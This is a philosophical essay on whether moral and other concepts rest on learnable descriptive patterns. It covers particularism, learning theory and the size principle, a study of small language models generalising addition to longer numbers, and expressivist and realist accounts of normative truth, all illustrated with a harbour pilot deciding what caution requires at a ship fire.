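Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith give the best-known argument of this kind in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000). They direct it against *moral particularists*, who doubt that morality depends on principles. The most prominent particularist, Jonathan Dancy, holds that whether a feature counts for or against an act depends on what else is true of the act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) gives the example that a remark's being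 funny may be a reason to make it on one occasion, a reason not to on another, and no reason at all on a third. If every feature behaves like this, right acts may share no descriptive pattern, which is what McDowell thinks may be true of courageous acts.

Jackson, Pettit and Smith begin with how much descriptive information affects our moral judgements. We hear that someone broke a promise, and we think she acted wrongly. Then we learn that she had to break it to save a life, and we change our minds. When we learn that many more people died as a result, we return to our original judgement. Their argument, which Tsu (2012), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, sets out in order to criticise, goes roughly like this:

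1. People learn the word "right" from a finite number of examples.
2. They can then apply it correctly to acts they have never met before.
3. The best explanation is that they have grasped something that right acts have in common.
4. Whether an act is right depends on its descriptive features, so what right acts have in common must be a pattern in those features.
5. Therefore a descriptive pattern unites the right acts, even if it is enormously complex and nobody can state it.

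The pattern need not be a single feature that every right act has. Wittgenstein thought that games share no such feature and are connected only by overlapping similarities. Suppose there are just four games. The first two share a feature F1, the second and third share F2, and the third and fourth share F3. Jackson, Pettit and Smith point out that all four have the feature of being F1 or F2 or F3.

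A pattern explains a learner's competence only if it extends beyond the examples. Without this condition, patterns might seem too easy to find, since any four games have in common that each is one of those four. Tsu accepts that this is different from having F1, F2 or F3. A learner can check whether a fifth game has F1, F2 or F3, but a list of the first four gives her no help with it.

Even if the argument succeeds, it doesn't establish which pattern unites the acts. Both of the pilot's principles describe patterns that extend to the fire, so someone could accept all five steps about "cautious" and still not know whether to tow the ship.

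### Prototypes, defaults and reminders

Particularists have to explain how anyone learns moral words if right acts have no common pattern. Nate Jackson (2016), who defends particularism using John Dewey's ideas about education, agrees that being unable to make sense of moral education would be a serious objection to the view. Dancy replies in *Can a Particularist Learn the Difference Between Right and Wrong?* (1999) that people may learn moral concepts from examples without relying on the kind of similarity that only his opponents can accept.

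Tsu appeals to the psychologist Eleanor Rosch, who found that people recognise a robin as a bird more quickly than they recognise a penguin as one. On her theory, people learn a concept by picking up features of its typical members, which other members may lack, and classify new things by their resemblance to the typical ones. He adds that if people simply grasped a feature common to all birds, it would be hard to see why penguins take longer.

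But resemblance to typical cases can itself be a pattern. Suppose people call an animal a bird if it has at least four of these six features: feathers, a beak, wings, eggs, flight and song. A robin has all six and a penguin has only four, which might explain why people recognise the penguin as a bird more slowly. Yet both satisfy the same descriptive condition, having at least four of the six features. To deny that there is a pattern, Dancy has to add that the importance of each feature changes from case to case in a way that no rule captures. That may be true of moral reasons, but Rosch's results do not establish it.

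Prototypes also don't settle what the pilot should do about the fire. Towing the ship and leaving it both resemble a typical cautious act, such as holding the tanker in fog, so the pilot still needs to know how much weight each resemblance deserves.

The philosopher John Horty suggests that people go beyond examples in a different way, by reasoning with *defaults*, which are generalisations that hold unless something defeats them. If we hear that Tweety is a bird, we conclude that Tweety flies, but we withdraw that conclusion if we then hear that Tweety is a penguin. Tsu thinks that someone can master the concept of a bird by mastering such defaults, even if no pattern covers every bird.

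Again, even if this describes the learner correctly, there may still be a pattern. A default with a finite list of exceptions becomes a rule without exceptions once the list is written into it. Immanuel Kant arguably thought that the happiness an act would produce counts in its favour when seeking it is consistent with the categorical imperative, and counts for nothing otherwise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the importance of happiness then depends on the context, but a principle determines how.

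Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge use this to argue for principles. They say that a person with practical wisdom can judge reliably in a full range of new circumstances. They think she could do this only if a finite number of features could be reasons, and a finite number of other features strengthened, weakened or cancelled those reasons in regular ways. Uri Leibowitz replies that practical wisdom may instead be a skill that extends to a wide range of cases but can fail in completely new ones.

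His reply also bears on step 2 of the argument from competence. People apply moral words successfully to new acts, but most new acts are much like old ones. The pilot's success with an unfamiliar tanker on another foggy morning is no evidence that her competence covers burning ships. If the fire is as unlike her earlier cases as it seems, we cannot infer a pattern by assuming that she would judge it correctly.

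Dancy also gives moral principles a modest use. In *Moral Reasons* (1993), he calls a principle a reminder of the importance that a property can have in suitable circumstances, a view that Kuusela quotes and defends in *A Particularist Account of Moral Principles*. A stock of principles then works as a checklist. The pilot might remind herself to consider what she could lose and whether she could stop once she had begun. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* suggests that the strongest defensible version of particularism may be one on which such principles are at best crutches that a morally sensitive person would not need.

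Rebecca Stangl objects that almost anything can matter in some circumstances. Folding your hands three times in an hour could be brave in strange enough circumstances, but nobody needs a principle about it. Being told that a property *can* matter also gives very little reason to think it matters now. And if a single case is enough to show that it can matter, no later case could refute the principle.

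Stangl suggests that particularists need principles about what is normally or presumptively relevant. But then it is hard to explain how someone could learn a principle from one case, such as when seeing one child bully another changes how a person thinks about teasing in general. Kuusela answers that formulating a principle is different from examining whether it is true. A single case may be enough for someone to formulate a principle, which then has to be justified. This seems a reasonable account of how people learn, but it does not solve the pilot's problem, because both of her principles would be on the checklist, which does not specify which matters more when they conflict.

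### Patterns in what people call right

Perhaps the pattern lies in people's shared way of life rather than in the acts, as McDowell's view suggests. Tsu gives the example of an elderly man who dresses in colourful clothes and dances for his aged parents. A Chinese observer may see this as filial piety. A foreigner could watch several such dances, notice everything they had in common, and still not know why they were pious.

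Jackson, Pettit and Smith reply that it is a platitude that words apply to things because of what those things are like. That is why we ask people who defend abortion how it differs from infanticide, and people who condemn contraception as unnatural why they do not condemn spectacles. If right acts had no pattern at the descriptive level, they think, it would be incredible that people apply the word "right" to them so consistently.

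Tsu replies that people consistently apply "jade" to two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, which differ in structure and chemical composition. He also argues that the platitude is empty until someone says how to measure similarity, because jadeite and nephrite are alike on some measures and unlike on others.

The example of jade doesn't show that people can learn a word without a pattern, because "either jadeite or nephrite" is a short description that a jeweller can use to classify stones she has never seen. Tsu would call this pattern trivial, since proving that wrong acts are all either killings or thefts would not show that morality rests on principles. He is right about that, but a moral principle has to explain *why* acts are right, whereas to explain how people learn a word we need only a pattern in the sense of some regularity that a finite person can detect.

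According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, both sides accept some form of *supervenience*, the idea that two acts cannot differ morally without differing in some other way. If supervenience holds, some true generalisations link descriptive features to moral ones. But these generalisations could be enormous lists full of irrelevant detail, and both sides generally agree that such lists are not moral principles because they explain nothing.

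How people use a word can also differ from what it correctly applies to. The neighbours who pay women half as much as men could use "fair" consistently. They share food equally, take turns, and pay women half, and they call all of this fair. A newcomer could learn the pattern from 50 examples and predict what they would call fair in a new case. Her success would show a descriptive pattern in what they *called* fair. The woman who objects to the wages would not deny that, but she thinks that part of what fits the pattern is unfair.

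So step 2 needs the word "correctly". If "correctly" means only that learners come to agree with the people around them, the argument establishes a pattern in the community's usage. If it means that learners recognise the acts that really are right, the argument assumes that moral words have correct applications to new cases. Jackson, Pettit and Smith could reply that the meaning of "right" comes from how competent people use it, so a pattern in their usage settles which acts are right, but they would need to defend that claim about meaning separately. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that their argument ultimately tries to derive moral principles from the meanings of moral words, and that this is unlikely to convince anyone drawn to particularism.

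### How many examples are enough

Learning theory, a branch of computer science and statistics, gives conditions under which a finite number of examples is enough to find a rule. Leslie Valiant's "A Theory of the Learnable" (1984) laid much of its foundation. Suppose a learner starts with a finite class H of candidate rules, one of which is true. She sees m cases, drawn independently at random from some source, along with the correct verdict on each. She adopts any rule in H that fits them all.

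The *error* of her rule is the probability that it gives the wrong verdict on another case from the same source. She wants an error below some small number ε, and she accepts a probability δ of failing to achieve this. It is enough that

m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

where |H| is the number of rules in H and ln is the natural logarithm.

A rule with an error of at least ε has a probability of at most 1 − ε of fitting one random case, and so at most (1 − ε)^m of fitting all m. There are at most |H| such rules, so the probability that any of them fits all m cases is at most |H|(1 − ε)^m. This is no greater than |H|e^(−εm), and the formula gives the values of m for which that bound is at most δ.

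For instance, suppose H contains 2^20 = 1,048,576 rules, as many as there were possible sequences of verdicts on twenty further harbour cases, and let ε and δ both be 0.05. Then ln|H| is about 13.86 and ln(1/δ) is about 3.00. Their sum divided by 0.05 is about 337.2, so 338 examples are enough. A particular rule that is wrong 5% of the time has about one chance in 34 million of fitting all 338. Doubling the number of rules would increase the number of examples needed by only about 14.

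This answers the sceptic, who stresses that countless rules fit any finite record, only if two assumptions hold. One is that the learner considers only a restricted class of rules, with the true rule among them. Suppose there are 1,000 types of case, and she treats every possible assignment of verdicts to them as a rule. There are then 2^1000 rules, and by the formula she needs 13,923 examples, or about 14 for each type. Because every combination of verdicts is allowed, learning about one type gives her no information about the others, so she would be learning the verdicts one by one.

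A learner who generalises must therefore exclude most of the contrived rivals before she sees any examples. Her brain or her upbringing may do this, and if the philosophers who appeal to naturalness are right, the excluded rules may also be poor candidates for what she means. But the theorem doesn't show that she was right to exclude them, because it assumes that one of the rules she kept is the true one. The sceptic asks what could make that rule the true one.

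The other assumption is that the new cases come from the same source as the old ones, in the same proportions. If the safer option always requires less intervention in cases from that source, as it did in the pilot's training, her two principles agree on every case the source can produce. So whichever is correct, the other has zero error. Even if she studied ten thousand more cases from the source, either principle would meet the theorem's guarantee.

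That source doesn't include the fire. Even if one case in a thousand were a burning ship, a rule that was wrong about all of them could still have an error of only 0.001, well below 0.05. The formula requires 16,859 examples to get the error below 0.001 with the same class of rules. If a kind of case never occurs in the source, no number of examples is enough, because the theorem only covers how often a rule goes wrong on the kinds that do occur there.

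Some theorists ask instead whether a learner would eventually settle on the right hypothesis if the examples never stopped. She might begin by assuming that all swans are white and change her mind once, if she sees a black one. In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) object that this approach does not answer Kripke, because it assumes that the words in the hypothesis keep their meaning as the sample grows. If "white" might apply to a different color after the thousandth swan, we do not know which swans would refute the hypothesis.

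### Why three examples can be so persuasive

People often generalise from far fewer than 338 examples. In experiments by Fei Xu and Joshua Tenenbaum (2007), adults and young children learned new words for groups of objects. After seeing one Dalmatian given a new name, they might apply the name to other dogs. After seeing three Dalmatians given the same name, they tended to restrict it to Dalmatians. If the word had meant "dog", it would have been a strange coincidence for all three examples to be Dalmatians.

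The *size principle* makes this precise. Suppose a narrow rule covers 10 types of case and a wide rule covers 40, including those 10. A teacher chooses three examples at random from the cases that the correct rule covers, and all three fall within the narrow rule. Each example had a 1/10 chance of being chosen if the narrow rule is correct, and a 1/40 chance if the wide rule is correct. The evidence therefore favours the narrow rule by (40/10)^3 = 64 to 1. A learner who initially thought the wide rule ten times as likely as the narrow one should now think the narrow rule 6.4 times as likely as the wide one.

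The calculation only works if the examples are drawn from the cases the rule covers. If someone instead picks cases at random from the whole world and says whether the rule covers each one, both rules predict the verdicts on these three cases equally well, so the ratio is 1 to 1.

In *Rational Learners and Moral Rules* (2016), Shaun Nichols and colleagues used the size principle to try to explain how children come to distinguish causing a bad outcome from allowing it. A rule against producing an outcome covers fewer acts than a rule against either producing it or letting it happen. The researchers examined records of adults talking to young children and found that almost all the relevant remarks concerned things someone had done. A child who assumed that these were fair samples of wrongdoing would have good reason to prefer the narrower rule.

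In their experiments, adults read about violations of unfamiliar rules and had to work out what else the rules prohibited. Participants who saw only examples of people actively causing an outcome tended to infer that the rule did not cover someone who merely allowed it. One example of someone intentionally causing the outcome was enough for them to choose this narrower rule. When the examples included someone who had allowed the outcome, participants tended to infer a broader rule that covered both.

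Under the size principle, one example is weak evidence, favouring the narrow rule by only 4 to 1 with the sizes above. Participants may already have expected rules to be about what people do when they began the experiment. Alisabeth Ayars and Nichols, in *Moral Empiricism and the Bias for Act-Based Rules* (2017), asked whether people could have learnt this expectation too. They taught some participants three rules against allowing an outcome and others three rules against producing one. The first group was more likely to think that a new rule also prohibited allowing an outcome. In a second study, three such rules had more effect than one. In a third, people who had read about laws that punish accidents were more likely to think that a new rule covered accidents.

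Goodman used the word *overhypothesis* for a belief about which kinds of generalisation to expect. These experiments suggest that people learn some of their overhypotheses, which would partly explain how a learner comes to have a restricted class of rules. People also learn what to expect when no rule mentions an act. Gerald Gaus and Nichols (2017) found that people who had learnt prohibitions tended to infer that unmentioned acts were allowed, while people who had learnt permissions tended to infer that such acts were forbidden.

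This helps explain why "intervene least" is a plausible rival rule. If instructors reprimand apprentices for reckless manoeuvres but hardly ever for waiting too long, an apprentice who reasons well may conclude that caution concerns actions rather than delays. But the experiments measure which rule people infer, and people can reason sensibly from a biased sample. If the instructors noticed reckless manoeuvres more often only because those were easier to see, their reprimands would be poor evidence of what caution requires.

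Applied to the pilot's record, the size principle can favour a third principle over both of hers. Suppose each of her two principles covers 40 types of cautious act, and they share 10, in which the safer option also requires less intervention. The third principle counts an act as cautious only if it has both properties, so it covers just those 10. If her 40 decisions were a random sample of all cautious acts, they would be 4^40 (more than a million billion billion) times as likely under the third principle as under either of the others. Yet under the third principle neither course is cautious in the fire, because towing takes more intervention and leaving the ship carries more risk.

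The pilot has a good reason to reject this result. Her cases were whatever happened in her harbour, not a random sample of all cautious acts, and for years nothing happened there that separated risk from intervention. Such cases are missing from her record because of conditions in the harbour, so we can infer very little about caution from their absence.

### Language models that learn to add

Kripke's example can also become an experiment, because a researcher can control exactly which sums a machine has learnt from. Barman and colleagues did this with language models, which are computer programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. They took six existing models and gave each further training on 50,000 addition sums, using numbers up to a certain length. They then tested the models on numbers of the same lengths, on numbers one or two digits longer, and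 on numbers three or four digits longer. An answer counted as correct only if every digit was right. After ordinary training, the models scored as follows:

| Model | Longest numbers in training | Within trained lengths | 1–2 digits longer | 3–4 digits longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 6 digits | 30.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| OPT-125M | 6 digits | 36.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| SmolLM-135M | 6 digits | 94.7% | 15.9% | 0.0% |
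| Llama-3.2-1B | 15 digits | 94.4% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20 digits | 76.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Lucie-7B | 30 digits | 98.6% | 13.6% | 2.3% |

The first two models could hardly add even within the trained lengths, so we learn little from their failures on longer numbers. But SmolLM, Llama and Lucie were each right at least 94% of the time within the trained lengths and almost never right on numbers a few digits longer, although the method of adding is the same.

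The researchers improved the results by building in more structure. They gave Qwen3-0.6B an extra signal marking each digit's column, but no instructions for carrying. Its score rose from 76.1% to 91.8% within the trained lengths, from zero to 72.9% on numbers one or two digits longer, and from zero to 34.2% on numbers three or four digits longer. Training on sums from the same range of lengths therefore led to very different results on longer sums, depending on the structure built in. This fits the results from learning theory on restricted classes of rules.

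In another test, each model received the rule itself, a step-by-step procedure for adding, and had to write out every step. Qwen3-32B, a larger model, got 90 out of 100 sums right with five-digit numbers and 39 with 35-digit numbers. It wrote out the steps correctly for only 24 of the 90 five-digit sums it got right, so a correct answer is poor evidence that a model followed the procedure it was given.

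Kripke's sceptic asks what makes an answer correct and makes no prediction about what anyone will answer. Barman and colleagues, however, think the puzzle about plus and quus predicts Lucie-7B's collapse on longer numbers. If the model had added 34-digit numbers perfectly, the sceptic could have chosen a version of quus that differs from addition only for numbers longer than that. Since perfect addition would not have refuted him, it is hard to see how the collapse could support him.

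The failures show that the answers these models tend to give, unlike those of a competent adder, do not match addition much beyond the trained lengths, but not exactly why. Barman and colleagues acknowledge that longer numbers test both a model's ability to represent a long numeral and its ability to carry out the procedure, and that their tests do not fully separate the two. The results are also weak evidence about what larger systems can do, because the six models in the table are small, with at most about seven billion adjustable parameters, and the researchers allow that other training methods or the use of tools may extend the range further.

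The experiment raises Kripke's question in another way. When a model gets a 34-digit sum wrong, we can say that it was adding and made a mistake, or that it was never following the rule for addition. The accuracy scores fit both descriptions. A dispositionalist would have to explain which of the model's responses result from interference, just as she would for someone who always forgets to carry.

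Barman and colleagues also note that other people continue to correct a speaker, whereas a model in a test is marked only against a fixed set of answers. They could mark the model's answers because each sum already had a correct answer, which is partly why they chose arithmetic. If they trained a model on the pilot's 40 decisions and its answer was to leave the burning ship at the quay, they would have to decide what caution requires before marking that answer right or wrong, because the 40 decisions would not settle it.

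## What makes a normative claim true or false

A claim about what caution requires in the case of the fire is normative, and philosophers disagree about what someone is doing when she makes such a claim. She may be reporting a fact, as she would if she said that the ship is 90 metres long. Or she may be doing something closer to recommending or approving, even though her sentence has the grammar of a report.

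The question arises for both "Towing the ship out is the cautious thing to do" and "The pilot ought to tow the ship out", but the two sentences are hard to judge for different reasons. McPherson and Plunkett (2020), in *Conceptual Ethics and the Methodology of Normative Inquiry*, observe that it is relatively clear which acts are betrayals and less clear how much it matters that an act is one. What someone ought to do, all things considered, obviously matters, but people argue bitterly over which act that is. "Cautious" is usually like "betrayal", since pilots agree about which acts are cautious in fog and gales but may still argue over whether a good pilot is always cautious. At the fire, they disagree about which act is cautious as well as how much caution matters.

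### Substantial and minimal truth

On a *substantial* conception of truth, a sentence is true if it correctly represents some fact. People who think "cautious" refers to a property of actions mean this when they say "Towing is cautious" is true. On a *minimal* conception, to call a sentence true is just to endorse it. "It is true that towing is cautious" adds only emphasis to "Towing is cautious", and we don't need a theory of what in the world makes it true. McDowell also said that the sentence is true if and only if towing is the cautious thing to do, but he thinks it states a fact that can't be stated in other words.

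Wright (1998), in *Comrades against Quietism*, sets out a minimal conception of truth. On this conception, a word expresses truth if it satisfies a few platitudes, such as that to assert something is to present it as true, and that being true is different from being justified. Sentences of a given kind can be true or false if people use them by agreed standards and they behave grammatically like statements, which requires them to make sense after "not", "if" and "she believes that". Talk about caution easily meets these conditions, as does talk about what is funny.

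Wright allows that truth may consist in different things in different subjects, and he compares it with identity. Identity follows the same logic for every kind of thing, but this ship is the one that docked yesterday because it followed a continuous path through space and time, whereas two lines have the same direction if they are parallel. Truth could likewise obey the same platitudes in physics and in comedy while consisting in something different in each. So the sentence about towing may well be true in the minimal sense, but that leaves open what its truth consists in.

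Frank Jackson, Graham Oppy and Michael Smith think this makes it too easy for moral sentences to count as true or false. They rely on the puzzle about motivation behind Smith's own theory of value. Assertions express beliefs, but "She ought to tow the ship out" seems to express a state of mind that moves people to act, and Hume held that no belief can do that by itself. So perhaps the sentence is neither true nor false. Wright replies that philosophers still argue over whether beliefs can motivate, so it can't be a platitude that every assertion expresses a belief in Hume's sense. The platitude is only that an assertion expresses a commitment, which people can doubt, defend and reason from.

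### How attitudes could earn talk of truth

Simon Blackburn calls his view *quasi-realism*. According to Hossein Khani's *Blackburn's Wittgenstein*, it begins with Hume's idea that people react to the world with sentiments and then talk as if the world contained matching properties. On this view, "Kicking dogs for fun is wrong" expresses disapproval. Philosophers call non-cognitivist views like this one *expressivist*. A. J. Ayer held one in the 1930s and concluded that moral sentences are neither true nor false. Blackburn objects that people don't treat morality this way, because they think kicking dogs for fun really is wrong. He also rejects Mackie's conclusion that all such judgements are false.

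He tries to keep both the attitudes and the talk of truth. First he explains what moral talk does in people's lives without mentioning moral facts. Then he adopts the minimal conception of truth, on which anyone entitled to say "kicking dogs for fun is wrong" is also entitled to say that it is true or a fact. He says he differs from a simple realist "not in the things you end up saying" but in the theory that gives you the right to say them.

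This helps the woman who objects to her neighbours' wages. A quasi-realist can say that paying women half would be unfair even if everybody approved of it. He condemns the wages in an imagined society where everybody approves of them, and his condemnation doesn't depend on anyone's approval, including his own. A critic may complain that he reached this verdict using only his own attitudes. Blackburn answers that nobody can reach a verdict without using the parts of the mind that reach verdicts. That answer is reasonable, but the woman's neighbours are equally entitled to say that the wages would be fair even if everybody objected.

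The pilot may also say, "I think towing is cautious, but I could be wrong." On Blackburn's account, she is admitting that her attitudes could improve as she learns more and reasons better, and that she might then judge differently. Andy Egan (2007) argued that this account leaves out one kind of doubt. Suppose her verdict would survive every change she could recognise as an improvement. She can still think that a colleague's equally stable verdict is mistaken, but it seems she cannot think the same of her own, and nothing about her explains the difference. Blackburn replied that he had never defined truth as whatever his improved self would accept. If so, he needs another account of what she expresses when she doubts a verdict that no improvement would change.

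Some expressivists would prefer not to depend on minimalism about truth. Tristram McPherson, in *Expressivism without Minimalism* (2022), argues that philosophers have usually underestimated the disadvantages of combining expressivism with minimalism and overestimated the disadvantages of giving minimalism up.

### Caution after "if"

Peter Geach, developing a point of Gottlob Frege's, raised the best-known difficulty for expressivism in the 1960s. It is now called the *embedding problem*. Consider this argument:

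1. Towing the ship out is the cautious thing to do.
2. If towing the ship out is the cautious thing to do, then the harbour master was wrong to forbid it.
3. So the harbour master was wrong to forbid it.

The colleague who would leave the ship at the quay can accept the second line without approving of towing. So if the words "towing the ship out is the cautious thing to do" get their meaning from expressing approval, they seem to mean one thing in the first line and another in the second. The argument is plainly valid, but this ambiguity would make it invalid, just as it is invalid to infer that a river bank lends money because banks lend money.

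An expressivist might answer that the argument is valid because its premises cannot be true while its conclusion is false. He can say this on a minimal account of truth, but only after he has explained what the conditional means, which is the point at issue.

In *Spreading the Word* (1984), Blackburn proposed that a conditional like this expresses an attitude towards combinations of attitudes. Someone who accepts the second line disapproves of approving of the tow without disapproving of the ban. If she accepts the first two lines and rejects the third, she has the combination she disapproves of. But this shows only that she fails to live up to her own standards, like a man who despises envy but envies his brother. He has not contradicted himself, whereas she has. Wright thinks the difficulties with the conditional, which Bob Hale pressed, seem decisive. Blackburn later took on the easier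 task of explaining how moral thought came to take the form of statements.

Allan Gibbard's reply, which many expressivists now follow, starts with complete states of mind instead of single attitudes. Imagine people who have made up their minds about every fact and have a plan for every situation. Each of them either counts towing as cautious or does not, and either condemns the ban or does not, which makes four kinds of people. The first premise excludes the two kinds who don't count towing as cautious. The conditional excludes those who count towing as cautious but do not condemn the ban. The only kind left condemns the ban. Someone who accepts both premises but rejects the conclusion has excluded all four kinds, so she cannot reach a complete state of mind without changing her mind about something. This explains why she is inconsistent and not just falling short of her own standards.

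But Gibbard assumes that planning to tow conflicts with rejecting that plan in the same way that believing something conflicts with denying it. Two beliefs conflict because they cannot both be true. An expressivist can't start by saying the same about plans, and Mark Schroeder has objected that Gibbard takes for granted the kind of conflict he needed to explain. Gibbard can answer that explanations of why beliefs conflict also stop somewhere. His method gets the logic right, unlike Blackburn's first proposal, but philosophers still disagree about how much of that logic it explains.

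### Saying what a word means

In *Meaning and Normativity* (2012), Gibbard extends this approach to meaning. He thinks that to say what someone means by a word is to say how she ought to use it. This "ought" governs which sentences she accepts in her own thinking, so a pilot who lies about the fire doesn't necessarily violate it. Jones ought to accept "68 + 57 = 125" if he means addition by "+", and "68 + 57 = 5" if he means quaddition. If the pilot means "having the lower chance of grave loss" by "cautious", she ought to accept "Towing is cautious" once she knows the figures are 2% and 15%.

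Gibbard takes this "ought" to express a plan, so for him, saying that Jones means addition is, roughly, planning to accept "125" for the case of being Jones, with his history and dispositions. Kripke's sceptic asked which fact about Jones determines that he means addition. On Gibbard's view, people with a complete list of facts about Jones would still have to judge what someone like him should accept, just as the pilot who knows the two percentages still has to judge what to do. According to Hossein Khani, Blackburn also thinks that people use "Jones means plus" to do something other than describe Jones.

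If Gibbard is right, the claim that "cautious" correctly applies to towing is itself normative. The pilot and her colleague cannot settle their dispute by first asking a neutral expert what the pilot has meant by "cautious", because the expert would have to judge what someone with her record ought to accept. Even so, an obligation to accept the sentence "Towing is cautious" would not be an obligation to tow.

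Critics agree that an answer of "5" is incorrect if Jones means addition, but deny that any "ought" follows from this alone. They argue that Jones should avoid incorrect answers because people should believe what their evidence supports, which is a norm for belief, not for meaning. Gibbard can reply that what Jones's evidence supports depends on what his sentences mean, so a claim about their meaning still has consequences for what he ought to accept. This reply seems to show that meaning bears on what people ought to accept, but not that this is all meaning consists in.

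### Tests for more than minimal truth

Blackburn thinks that we have to justify speaking of moral claims as if they stated facts, because they do not describe the world as physics does. Wright thinks this starting point is premature, because realists and their opponents are still arguing about what it is to describe the world in the full sense. In *Truth and Objectivity* (1992) he let moral claims count as true or false from the outset and proposed tests for whether their truth amounts to anything more.

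One test is whether the supposed facts explain anything besides people's beliefs about them. Wright says that facts which explain more than this have a *wide cosmological role*. The heat of the ship's deck explains why the paint blisters and a hose splits, as well as why the pilot believes the deck is hot. If the fact that towing is cautious explains anything, it seems to do so because people judge towing cautious, or because towing carries the lower chance of loss, which can be described without the word "cautious". Another test, which Wright applied to colour and shape, is whether the best opinion determines the truth or only reflects it.

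The test most relevant to the pilots is *cognitive command*. Talk about a subject has cognitive command if we can know in advance that any disagreement about it must involve a fault in someone's judgement, such as missing information, inattention, a bad inference or prejudice. Suppose two crews measure the depth of the water over the same rock, and one reports nine metres while the other reports twelve. We know before asking either crew that someone misread the line, forgot the tide or made some other mistake. When two people disagree about whether a joke is funny, we can't know in advance that either of them is at fault.

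We must be able to identify the fault without first deciding who is right. Otherwise the pilot could say that her colleague is at fault for failing to see that towing is cautious, and by that standard every kind of talk would pass, including jokes. Wright also excuses disagreements that arise only because a word is vague. That would not help the claim about towing, because if "cautious" has no definite application to the fire, the claim isn't definitely true.

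Blackburn doubts that the test is independent of the view it is supposed to replace. To decide whether a moral disagreement shows a *cognitive* fault, we have to ask whether it comes instead from a lack of imagination or sympathy, or from a difference of policy. Those are the considerations that lead people to expressivism. He seems right, but the test can still help clarify what a realist about caution would have to show.

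### When the reasons run out

The pilot and her colleague share the record of 40 decisions and accept the same figures. Suppose they have also studied each other's accidents, found no error in each other's reasoning, and still disagree. In *Reflective Equilibrium*, Potter (2010) examines disagreements like this, in which people have no further justifications to offer but still apply a concept differently. He borrows McDowell's idea of a *sensitivity*, the pattern in which someone applies a concept without relying on any further reason.

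One of his examples, taken from the philosopher Cora Diamond, is the disagreement between vegetarians and meat-eaters. Philosophers usually reconstruct it as a dispute about how much animals suffer, or about a principle against causing easily avoidable suffering. But many vegetarians would not eat a wild animal that had died by accident, even though no one had made it suffer for food. They see it as a fellow creature, and feel about eating it somewhat as most people would feel about eating a dead cousin. A meat-eater may agree with them about what animals can feel but not see animals as fellow creatures.

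Diamond regards the vegetarian's way of seeing animals as preferable, and Alice Crary writes similarly of sensitivities that deepen. Potter replies that people who say this already share the sensitivity they praise. Their descriptions of animals may lead others to share it, but he considers this conversion rather than a demonstration that those others were mistaken.

He calls a disagreement *opaque* if nobody could show, even in ideal circumstances, that either side is in error, and *faultless* if neither side is in error. Every faultless disagreement is opaque, but an opaque one may still involve an error that nobody can prove. The pilots' disagreement appears to be opaque, whether it is about what is cautious or what she ought to do, but it doesn't follow that it is faultless.

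This is still a problem for a realist who relies on cognitive command. He has to show that there *must* be a fault in one of the pilots, not just that there could be. Since they have the same information and neither has reasoned badly, the fault would have to be something like a prejudice, and each pilot can say that the other's career has produced one. Unless the realist can name a fault without taking sides about the ship, he has no reason to think that claims about caution have cognitive command in cases like this one. They might have it in easier cases, since everyone would look for a mistake in the judgement of a pilot who called it cautious to race through a crowded ferry lane.

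Potter finds it more plausible that disagreements like those about meat are faultless. But neither pilot can easily call their disagreement about the fire faultless while keeping their own opinion. If she asserts that towing is cautious, even on the minimal conception she must call the sentence true and her colleague's denial false. She can allow that he has been as careful as she has, and that his only failing is that he reached the wrong verdict. To say that he hasn't failed even in that way, she would have to withdraw her claim or say that they mean different things by "cautious".

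### Cautious and cautious*

Suppose speakers in two ports do mean different things, and philosophers have worked out exactly what. In the pilot's harbour, "cautious" definitely applies to towing the ship out. In the other port, people use a word we can write as "cautious*", which definitely applies to leaving the ship at the quay. They praise pilots for being cautious* and suspend the licences of those who are not. Horgan and Timmons's argument about Moral Twin Earth concerned whether speakers like these disagree. Eklund (2026), in *Expressivism and Alternative Normative Concepts*, asks what follows if each community has its own concepts and makes no mistakes with them.

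A pilot who had mastered both "cautious" and "cautious*" would know that towing is cautious and leaving the ship is cautious*, and she could then ask which she ought to do. The existence of a rival to "cautious" is no great threat as long as everybody shares the word "ought". A problem arises if the other port also has "ought*", which guides people's actions as "ought" does but applies to different acts. Then she ought to tow, and she ought* to leave the ship. She can add that she ought to do what she ought to do, but people in the other port can say just as truly that she ought* to do what she ought* to do. Likewise, if she has reasons to prefer her own concepts, she has reasons* to prefer theirs.

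This does not threaten everyone who believes in normative facts. A *mere realist*, in Eklund's terms, holds that some normative claims are objectively true, and she can accept that there are facts both about what people ought to do and about what they ought* to do. An *ardent realist* also thinks that reality itself favours some actions, so she needs some sense in which "ought" is privileged over "ought*". If "privileged" is a normative word, the other port will have its own word, "privileged*", and its concepts will be privileged*. If "privileged" is a descriptive word, it is hard to see why a pilot deciding how to act should care whether it applies. Eklund says that he may accept that there is no further question. Normative pluralists also do without a privileged standpoint. *Non-Conceptual Normative Pluralism and the Dualism of Practical Reason* (Hambly 2024) describes them as holding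 that there are truths about what someone ought to do according to some system or standpoint, but none about what she ought *simpliciter* to do.

Learning more about the word "ought" will not help the ardent realist. *Conjuring Ethics from Words* criticises philosophers who draw conclusions about obligation from the meanings of such words. One of its targets is Stephen Finlay's claim that every sentence with "ought" contains an unspoken phrase beginning "in order that". Even if "She ought to tow" meant "In order that fewer people die, she ought to tow", somebody from the other port could accept this and still ask why she should pursue that end.

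Clarke-Doane (2026), in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, makes this point against Timothy Williamson, whose 2025 book argues that people often know mind-independent normative truths. Clarke-Doane grants that they do, but argues that if we ought to kill one person to save five and ought* not to, even someone who knew everything about what words refer to could not tell us whether to do it.

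### What realists and expressivists answer

A realist might say that "ought" picks out a more natural property than "ought*". Clarke-Doane answers with Eklund's example of two communities that use "tasty" for different foods. If one community's word picked out the more natural property because everything its members like contains a certain chemical element, nobody would conclude that they have better taste.

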